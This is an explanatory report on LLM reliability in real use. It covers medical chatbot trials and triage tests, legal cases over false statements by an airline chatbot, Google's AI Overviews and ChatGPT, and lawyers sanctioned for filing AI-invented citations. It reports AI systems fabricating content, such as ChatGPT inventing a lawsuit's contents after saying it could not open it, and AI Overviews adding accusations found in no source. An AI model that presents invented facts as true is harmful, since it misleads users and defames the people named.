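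Simulated patients predicted the results of real participants poorly, although they seem closer to real use. The Oxford-led team had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use lay language and no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Across scenarios, their scores were unrelated to human scores for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing a course of action. They also varied much less than real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

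Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, found a similar problem when models stood in for people deciding whether to accept an answer. They used an earlier experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the matter up. People relied on confidently worded answers 83% to 90% of the time and on hesitant ones 6% to 15% of the time, depending on the subject. The best of the larger models that Wang and Hu tested missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. They tested only open models against one human experiment, so a stronger model might do better, but researchers would have to check it against people before using it as a stand-in.

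Asking users whether they are satisfied does not solve the problem either. After the medical trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical purposes, although they had done no better. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six models along with a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. The description affected how people rated the model even after they had used it, but not the quality of their work. Whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it predicted how their opinion of it changed, but how well they had done did not. The tasks were making images, writing messages and inventing acronyms, where people could see what they had produced. A patient who has received wrong advice may have even less evidence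 for judging the model.

### Do newer models do better?

All three models in the trial date from 2024, and OpenAI had phased out the tested version of GPT-4o by the time the results appeared. Citing internal data, a company spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question and made fewer serious errors. More follow-up questions should reduce the first loss but may do little for the second, which depends on what people do with the answer. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better.

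Researchers have begun to study newer systems with patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested one in a primary care clinic. A feasibility study is a sensible first step, but it tests whether a system is workable in a clinic, not whether people at home make better decisions with it.

Most of the debate about newer products has instead centred on written cases. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its triage (its judgement of how urgently a patient needs care) in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and a remark that might bias the answer. The chatbot had to choose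 a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

The chatbot recommended less urgent care than the doctors' answer key did in 51.6% of the emergencies. It also recommended medical care in 64.8% of cases that patients could monitor at home. When those cases described only symptoms, with no test results or vital signs, the rate was 95.3%.

The 51.6% figure covers only two illnesses and represents 33 of 64 responses. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for the other five. The team later added four textbook emergencies (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 responses.

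The same caution applies to that perfect score, because the 128 responses came from eight written cases, each repeated 16 times with small changes. A reviewer of the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues pointed out that such repetition is a weak stress test if the changes hardly affect the answer. Eight independent successes would rule out only failure rates above about 31%, at 95% confidence.

The team also found that ChatGPT Health's crisis message appeared erratically. In one case, a patient had thoughts of suicide and had identified a method. The message appeared in all 16 runs that described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that included laboratory values and vital signs.

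### How the form of the answer changes the score

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health under conditions unlike an ordinary chat. They instructed it to use only the information in the message and to choose one lettered answer, even if it would normally ask a question first. They defended the tidy cases as best-case conditions and argued that performance was unlikely to be better with the incomplete messages real users send.

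*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the format mattered. In the first version, by Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, which used 17 new cases, models did 6.4 percentage points better with patient-style messages. In an asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, but in every run when they could answer in their own words.

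The latest version adds a larger test, which reverses that result. The team ran the 60 original cases through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer. A doctor checked that the patient-style versions kept the original facts and urgency.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
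|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Patient-style messages with free-text answers, the combination closest to a real chat, did worst. The team no longer claims that natural conversation fixes the models' poor performance. But most of these failures were less alarming than the label suggests. Each free-text answer that counted as under-triage was scored C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours), but in the symptom-only emergency cases the actual advice was to be seen the same day. For the diabetes case without test results, the models typically said that this looked like ketoacidosis, told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, and recommended the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient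 could not check. Two LLM judges, told to score only the main recommendation, often marked this as C. A doctor who reviewed a small sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe and disagreed with the benchmark's classification of the asthma case as an emergency.

These results make it hard to treat 51.6% as the rate at which health chatbots miss emergencies, because a similar figure can appear or disappear depending on the answer's format. They do not show that the chatbots are safe. The team had no access to ChatGPT Health, so it tested the underlying kind of model instead. The model also generated a new answer for each format, so the comparison cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it.

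No patients took part in the test, which matters most for the answers that looked safest. About 60% of the free-text replies made urgent care depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended after one reply. A plan to check ketones and go to hospital if they are high works only if the patient owns a meter, understands the instruction and follows it. Participants in the Oxford-led trial often failed to use a correct suggestion that was already on the screen, so patients may not act on the conditional part of a plan. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to give models scripted answers to their questions. That would show whether the models ask good questions, but finding out what people do after reading a reply requires human participants.

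### When doctors use the same tools

Doctors know which facts to report and can judge a list of diagnoses, so they should be better placed to avoid both losses, but the evidence is mixed. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer.

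Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025) suspected that part of the problem was how doctors and the model worked together. They built a version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy US doctors took part. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82% after seeing the model's. Doctors using conventional resources scored 75%. The model alone scored slightly higher than either group that used it (the paper gives both 87% and 90%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

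The trial succeeded partly because the doctors pasted the whole written case into the system, so the model did not depend on them to choose the relevant facts. The system also had to lay out disagreements, which gave the doctors something specific to check. The model was instructed to form its own opinion first, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so when it could already see the doctor's answers, which would make its second opinion a weaker check than it appears.

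Results from other fields also suggest that a person working with an AI may not do better than either one alone. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, discuss a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on human-AI collaboration, and conclude that combining the two often does worse than the stronger partner would alone. However, the experiments varied enormously, and most used simpler systems that predate today's LLMs. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence that human-AI teams need testing than of how much a doctor would gain or lose by using a current model.

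The largest study in real clinics found a benefit from GPT-4o, the same model that had helped the public so little. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. About half the clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on the model that read their notes and looked for mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The drop in diagnostic errors was roughly one for every 18 visits.

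Penda had to redesign the tool to achieve this. In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version ran in the background and showed green when it found no problem, yellow for an optional warning, and red for a serious concern that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

Small choices about timing and thresholds mattered. Penda tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Too many red warnings annoyed them, so the team set a more lenient threshold for gaps in the patient's history. The tool's effect grew once Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that initially triggered a red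 warning fell from 45% to 35% over the study, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the errors.

It is less clear that patients got better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Employees of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study, although the doctors who rated the visits were independent. Unlike participants in the British trial, who had only the chatbot, patients in Nairobi had a trained clinician who collected the facts, made the decision and remained responsible for it. The clinic's own quality team also reviewed the tool's output.

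### What to test before claiming reliability in use

To claim that the public can rely on its medical chatbot, a provider needs evidence from people using it. These people should resemble the intended users, including those who write badly or in a second language, and they should begin the conversation in their own words. The test has to let the chatbot ask questions, and it has to score what people decide to do. It also needs a comparison group, because a chatbot that is right half the time may be better than no help but worse than a good public website.

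Testers need to set separate limits for missed emergencies and needless hospital visits. They will also have to include many more independent emergencies than the two or six illnesses in the ChatGPT Health study, and weight the results by how often each kind of case comes up in real use. Testing should start with written scenarios, because nobody gets hurt. If people do well on them, the next trials can involve real symptoms under a clinician's supervision, with follow-up to see whether patients' health improves.

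A large provider could afford to run a trial like the British one for each major release, and publish the results before making claims about the new version. Providers may object that models change faster than trials can report, and the British trial did appear 16 months after it finished collecting data in October 2024. But the data collection took under two months, payments to the 1,298 participants came to only about £2,900, and the scenarios, answer key and code are available for reuse.

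At present, providers can largely choose whether to explain such results. When the New York Times asked about the British results, OpenAI replied with internal figures and Meta did not respond, and the newspaper had no power to require an explanation. Nobody in the trial came to harm, but someone harmed by following the same advice at home would have had to complain to the company or sue it, as other users and their families have done over chatbot advice.

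## False statements by an airline's chatbot and by Google's search summaries

A Canadian airline passenger sued after believing false information from the airline's chatbot and losing money, and two German publishers sued over false statements about them in Google's search summaries. Both cases largely succeeded. Similar complaints have been less successful in the United States, where a person who sues for defamation has to prove fault.

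### A refund rule that did not exist

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

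Moffatt booked flights both ways at full price, applied for the reduction on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline into the following February. An Air Canada employee then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal without a lawyer.

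In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal recorded the airline as arguing that it could not be liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline did not explain why. That was broader than the argument it is often said to have made, that its chatbot was a separate legal person. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, concluded that the airline's position in effect made the chatbot a separate entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

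Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer, and the chatbot had contradicted the policy page. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at full price.

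The tribunal needed very little evidence to find Air Canada negligent. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and the decision mentions no evidence of how the airline had tested it. Air Canada's main defense was that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on its site. A company that said more about its precautions might have done better.

Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The decision's own figures for fares, charges and taxes give damages of $670.88, because it contains two addition errors of ten dollars each.)

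The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also does not establish that the chatbot was an LLM. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been an older kind of program. But the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a scripted chatbot or an outdated web page.

### Two publishers and a scam they had no part in

Google's AI Overviews are short, model-written answers to searches, shown with the usual links. In January 2026, when someone typed the name of the German online bookshop Verlagshaus24 into Google, the search box suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". The overview for the suggested search began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices.

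The overview also listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers on what to do. The shop belonged to a Munich publishing house whose subsidiary, GeraMond, publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The overview described both as companies that trapped customers in subscriptions and often changed their names to avoid being traced. It also linked them to unrelated firms. One of its main sources was a law firm's warning about somebody else, which did not mention the publishers.

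The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and also sent the complaint by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February, the search still produced similar text. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed, and a later version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

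The publishers applied for an interim injunction, a court order that takes effect before any full trial. The Munich Regional Court, LG München I (2026), granted most of what they asked for in its judgment of 28 May 2026 (26 O 869/26). The decision depended on whose statement the overview was. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains the two kinds of liability involved. Someone who violates another's rights directly is liable from the start, while someone who only contributes to a violation by others, as a search engine does when it links to a defamatory page, has to act only after learning of an obvious violation.

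The court treated Google as a direct violator because it considered the overview Google's own content. Unlike a list of links, the overview contained a newly worded answer, arranged under its own headings, and advice. Most importantly, it contained claims that were not on any of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the system and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it had to accept the results as its own.

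Google relied on two protections. The first was a European law that shields hosts, which store material that other people supply. LG München I rejected this defence because Google had done more than store material. The second was a limit that Germany's highest civil court had placed on the duties of search engines, because people could not make practical use of the internet without them and because a search engine cannot investigate the truth of pages whose authors it has no contact with. LG München I found that neither reason applied, since people can find their way around the internet with links alone and Google can check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone.

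Another practical reason for refusing the protection was that the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim whose case took some investigation would have nobody to hold to account.

Google also pointed to real customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court said that Google had to support the damaging factual claims, and that reviews by unknown users did not show that they were true. It gave Google's freedom of expression limited weight because an algorithm produced the overview, which mainly served Google's business rather than expressing anyone's convictions.

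The order forbids Google to repeat the listed statements as they appeared in the overviews. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of Google's managers for up to six months. The court found the overview's new wording insufficient because Google had given no binding promise and could not rule out that the old claims would return. It also declined to limit the order to Germany. But it rejected the publishers' objection to a claim that they worked with a particular debt-collection firm, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publishers had not shown it to be false.

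Google said on 12 June 2026 that it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling*, 2026). It said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. The publishers can enforce the order in the meantime.

A second German ruling suggests where this kind of liability may end. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, compares the Munich judgment with a Berlin court's ruling four days later. A perfume maker objected to AI Overviews that named its brands and directed users to sellers of cheaper imitations. The Berlin court found that Google had not used the trade marks in its own commercial communication. Google sells no perfume, and the text stayed close to the search results, with a link for each statement.

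SKW Schwarz argue that the two decisions are compatible because both courts asked whether the output looked like a search result or like a statement by Google. That seems right, although trade mark law addresses a narrower question than the law on reputation. A summary that accurately repeated a defamatory web page would be a harder case than either. The Munich court gave two grounds for its decision: Google had rewritten the material, and the summary contained invented claims. A higher court might accept only the second.

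Other German courts have issued similar rulings. Vetrugno lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm on competition law and personality rights, including one about a chatbot's fabrication. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle some of these questions nationwide.

### Warnings and fault in American defamation law

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in Georgia over an answer ChatGPT gave a journalist. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that the journalist, Frederick Riehl, was researching a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he gave it a link to the same document, it replied that it could not open links. He kept trying, and it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's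 money. The real lawsuit was about something else. Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and the ABA Journal adds that he never published it.

In May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and had just read that it could not open the document.

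The second ground was fault. Walters had to show at least ordinary negligence, meaning that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable publisher in its position would. He offered no evidence of what such a publisher would do, while OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in reducing errors. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

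Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman considers the case so weak that it teaches only limited lessons. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, because OpenAI, as the leading company, largely sets the standard it has to meet.

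Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a stronger claim than Walters in some respects. He sued over 22 statements that he says Google's AI products made between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and a conviction for assault. Google told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named "a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

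In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026. At this stage, a Delaware court asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win if the alleged facts were true, so she did not find Google liable or decide whether any of the allegations were true. Adams postponed considering Google's warnings because she did not yet have evidence of their wording or of who had seen them.

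She distinguished *Walters* partly because Starbuck says he told Google about the problem. He posted complaints in 2023 and 2024, exchanged emails with a Google employee, and sent the company letters dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. Google's legal department received at least one of them before the earliest statement in the suit, on 14 August. The second letter left only two days to fix the problem before that statement, but the last statement came more than two months later. According to the complaint, the false claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 appeared on four dates in August.

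Some of Starbuck's other evidence looks much weaker. He relies on supposed admissions by Google's AI that it had a deliberately engineered bias against him and had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 people. Adams allowed these allegations because she could not rule out, before seeing evidence, that the system had access to such facts. But a model can generate a false confession or user count as easily as a false conviction, and Google's records would be far better evidence on both points. The case now moves to discovery, where each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, so Google may have to explain under oath what happened to Starbuck's complaints even if he loses.

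A third American suit raises the same issue about notice. James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired a television series, says that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, once citing a Wikipedia article that did not say so. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September. In an amended complaint of 14 October, whose claims he has not yet had to prove, Keene alleges that the false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google they were wrong.

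### How the required level of fault changes the result

| Case | Who complained | Fault the complainant had to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | A customer who believed the chatbot | Lack of reasonable care | Damages and costs of $812.02 |
| Munich judgment | Two companies that the overview accused | None, for an order to stop | Interim injunction, which Google plans to appeal |
| *Walters* | A public figure accused in one chat | Actual malice | OpenAI won; the court found no negligence either |
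| *Starbuck* | A public figure who says many users saw the claims | Actual malice | The suit continues, with no finding on liability |

If the Munich publishers had sued for damages in Georgia over the same overview, the evidence they needed would have depended on whether they counted as private parties or public figures. As private parties, they would have had to show what a careful provider of AI summaries does and that Google did less. Google could have answered with expert evidence about its efforts to reduce errors, as OpenAI did. The publishers' best evidence would probably have been the overview of 10 February, because Google had received their complaint eight days earlier. As public figures, they would also have needed evidence about what the responsible people at Google knew.

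A liability rule that depends on what employees knew fits LLMs badly. A reporter or editor may have known that a newspaper's statement was false, but usually nobody at the provider has read the false statement an LLM generates. The rule therefore protects the provider for almost every first error. A complaint changes this if it reaches somebody who can act on it. But the model may produce a different falsehood the next day, and the provider can say that it had no notice of that one.

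The German court avoided these difficulties because it was deciding whether to order Google to stop, which does not require fault. Under German law, a claim for damages normally does. The Munich judgment therefore does not make Google pay for every mistake, and the publishers received no compensation for the weeks when the text was online. The court also left open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not compared the text with its sources.

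In the United States, a further question is whether Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, also covers text that an AI generates. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer explain why it does not. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its *Starbuck* motion, arguing instead that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage.

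### Asking a regulator to correct the record

People in Europe can also use data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. The Munich publishers could not use it, because it protects only individuals, but someone in Keene's position in Europe could. A complaint to a data protection authority is free, and the authority can order a correction without proof of a damaged reputation.

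The privacy group noyb, based in Vienna, has brought two such complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could only block answers about the person, which would also have blocked accurate information. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The invented story correctly gave his home town and number of children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI gave it access to web search, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model.

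These complaints show that the accuracy principle is technically difficult to apply to LLMs. A company can correct a wrong birthday in a customer database by changing one entry. An LLM may have no such entry, because it generates the date from weights that also affect many other answers. The provider can filter the output or have the model look up a reliable source, and either may protect the person well enough in practice. Whether that satisfies a duty to correct the data depends partly on whether the authority looks at what the model contains or only at what it outputs.

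### Answering for an AI as for an employee

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in June 2026 that a deployer should answer for an AI as it would for a human agent. *Moffatt* shows why this rule is appealing. If a call-centre employee had told Moffatt about the 90-day rule, Air Canada could hardly have argued that the employee, rather than the airline, owed Moffatt the money. A company should not escape its obligations by replacing staff with software. It is also better placed than the customer to negotiate with the software's supplier.

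The main objection is that companies could not offer LLMs if they had to pay for every error. The court in *Walters* took this view when it refused to treat releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes as negligence in itself. In a passage that Goldman quotes, the court wrote that such a rule would make OpenAI liable "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". Google made a similar argument at the hearing in Munich, but LG München I noted that Google had offered no evidence.

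The weight of this objection depends on how often the errors happen and what each one costs. Google says that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) cites a recent study that found the summaries regularly give incorrect information and contain facts that the cited sources do not support. Both could be true at Google's scale. If a service wrote 100 million summaries a day about named people and companies, and one in a million contained a damaging falsehood, there would be 100 new victims every day, even though 99.9999% of the summaries were free of such errors. Handling 100 complaints a day is an ordinary expense for a large company, but paying 100 sets of damages a day could be a very large one.

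But treating an AI like an employee would not make a company liable for every error. An employer is usually liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer was careful, but the employee must have done something wrong. For an AI, the test could be whether a person who made the same statement from the same information would have been careless. An employee who read a warning about one firm and accused another would have been careless, and so would a researcher who could not open a document and made up its contents, as ChatGPT did in *Walters*. Under this test, OpenAI might have lost the argument about negligence, although Walters would still have had no damage and no reader who believed the story.

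The comparison is less helpful where liability depends on a state of mind. A person who invents a criminal conviction knows it is invented. When a model invents one, courts would have to decide whether anything in the model counts as knowing that, or keep looking for someone at the company who knew.

Strict rules also have a drawback for readers. The law firm's warning in the Munich case was apparently about a real business, and people considering a subscription with it would want to see the warning. If providers must be able to prove every damaging claim, the easiest response is to stop summarising complaints about anyone. Consumers would then lose accurate warnings along with false ones, although they could still find the original pages through ordinary links.

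A reasonable compromise would be to require a provider to stop a false statement whether or not it was at fault, and to pay damages only if a person would have been careless in making it. This would have given the publishers their order and Moffatt the refund without making OpenAI pay Walters for a harm he did not suffer. It would do less for people who never find out what a system has told others about them. (Physical injury is a separate matter, for which Europe has special rules on defective products.)

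### Can a company tell its users to check?

Air Canada, Google and OpenAI all argued in some form that the user could have found out the truth. Air Canada pointed to the link in the chatbot's reply. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

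Google's lawyers argued that users can follow the links under an overview and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be so but did not excuse Google. German courts already hold newspapers responsible for a front-page headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview was also complete in itself, and nothing in its text suggested that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

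OpenAI was the only one of the three to succeed with this argument. Under its terms, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy", as the think tank AEI notes in its discussion of the case. Goldman observes that if such warnings are enough to defeat a claim, suing over AI defamation will be pointless. The ruling does not go quite that far. Riehl had seen more than a general notice. He had also seen ChatGPT's message that it could not read the document, and he already had material that contradicted its answer, whereas a stranger who asks about a job applicant has no such clues.

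General warnings also become less effective as models improve. A notice that a system "can make mistakes" appears beside every answer, so it does not help a reader pick out the false ones. The company would like people to check the answers, but they tend to stop checking a system that is usually right, as Li and colleagues argue. A specific warning is more useful, such as a notice that the system could not open a source or that two sources conflict about which company is meant.

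How much checking we can expect also depends on the reader. Moffatt was arranging to travel after a death and had no special knowledge of airline fares. A professional who failed to check would be harder to excuse, having relevant training, access to the original sources, and clients who pay for that checking.

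## Lawyers who filed invented court cases

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and a judge has to be able to assume that each decision exists and says what the lawyer claims. Since 2023, courts around the world have caught lawyers citing decisions that an LLM had made up.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such cases, the reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find the decisions, so the court ordered Mata's lawyers to provide them. They handed in supposed copies that ChatGPT had also written.

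In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they had stood by the citations after others questioned them. His order, *Mata v Avianca* (2023), applied a federal rule that limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the same lawyers and others like them from similar conduct.

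Castel attached one of the fake decisions to his order as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial databases that American lawyers use to check citations, at first reproduced the fake decision's full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within a few days.

### The English High Court's warning

Two years later, the High Court in London considered two similar cases together. In the first, Frederick Ayinde challenged the London borough of Haringey for not housing him while it reviewed a decision about his needs. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five court rulings that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council had to house him during the review, although the statute only permits this.

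The council's solicitor wrote in February 2025 that he could not find the cases, and two weeks later that they did not exist. The law centre that had hired the barrister referred to "cosmetic errors" in a reply she had drafted, and refused to explain them. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and another company. His solicitor relied on legal research that Al-Haroun had done himself, partly with AI tools. Eighteen of the 45 citations put before the court were to cases that did not exist, including a decision attributed to the judge who was reading them.

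In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) held that lawyers must check AI research against an authoritative source before using it, even when somebody else did the research. Al-Haroun's solicitor plainly failed to do this. But he did not know the citations were fake, and carelessness is not enough for contempt of court, which can bring up to two years in prison.

Ayinde's barrister was in a worse position. She denied using AI to do the research but could not say where the cases came from. The court thought she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it in a witness statement, and either would be contempt. It still decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because it could not use proceedings against her alone to examine the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work. It referred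 her to the barristers' regulator and asked the regulator to look into her supervision too. It referred the solicitors in both cases to their own regulator.

Lawyers already had plenty of guidance about AI, but Sharp concluded that guidance alone was not working. She warned the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers that in future cases the court would ask what they had done to make sure their lawyers followed the guidance.

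### A suspension in 2026

On 3 June 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, sanctioned the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche*. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the court fined them $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a certification requirement on their firm for two years.

The lawyers had filed a motion to correct their errors. The court wrote that it might have imposed lesser sanctions if they had used that motion to disclose their use of AI and apologise. It said that a lawyer who discovers such an error must "immediately alert the court and opposing counsel of the error and disclose its source".

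Other courts have likewise held lawyers responsible for both the original mistake and their explanation of it. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the legal claims those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up, and the penalties and fees came to about $110,000.

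### Why lawyers have to answer

An invented case in a court filing is much more likely to be discovered than a chatbot's bad advice to a patient at home, because opposing lawyers are paid to find weaknesses in the argument. A named person also signs the filing, and in US federal courts that signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The judge can demand an explanation and impose a penalty, and a professional body can end the lawyer's career.

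The opponent may also recover the cost of checking. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who ended a case because of AI-generated citations, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Such awards give opponents a good reason to check citations, but ending a case can also punish a client who knew nothing about them.

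These checks can fail together, because the same false statement could get past all the lawyers and judges if they rely on similar tools. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI to argue. Charlotin's database also includes some orders by judges.

### What the professional rules require

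The American Bar Association (ABA) applied lawyers' existing duties to LLMs in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is guidance, and the binding rules come from states and courts. It covers four duties that bear on invented cases:

- **Competence.** Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and cannot do, and must keep it up to date.
- **Verification.** They must review what a tool produces. How closely depends on the tool and the task, but before filing anything they must check the citations and correct any errors.
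- **Supervision.** Managers must set clear policies on the use of AI and see that staff receive training.
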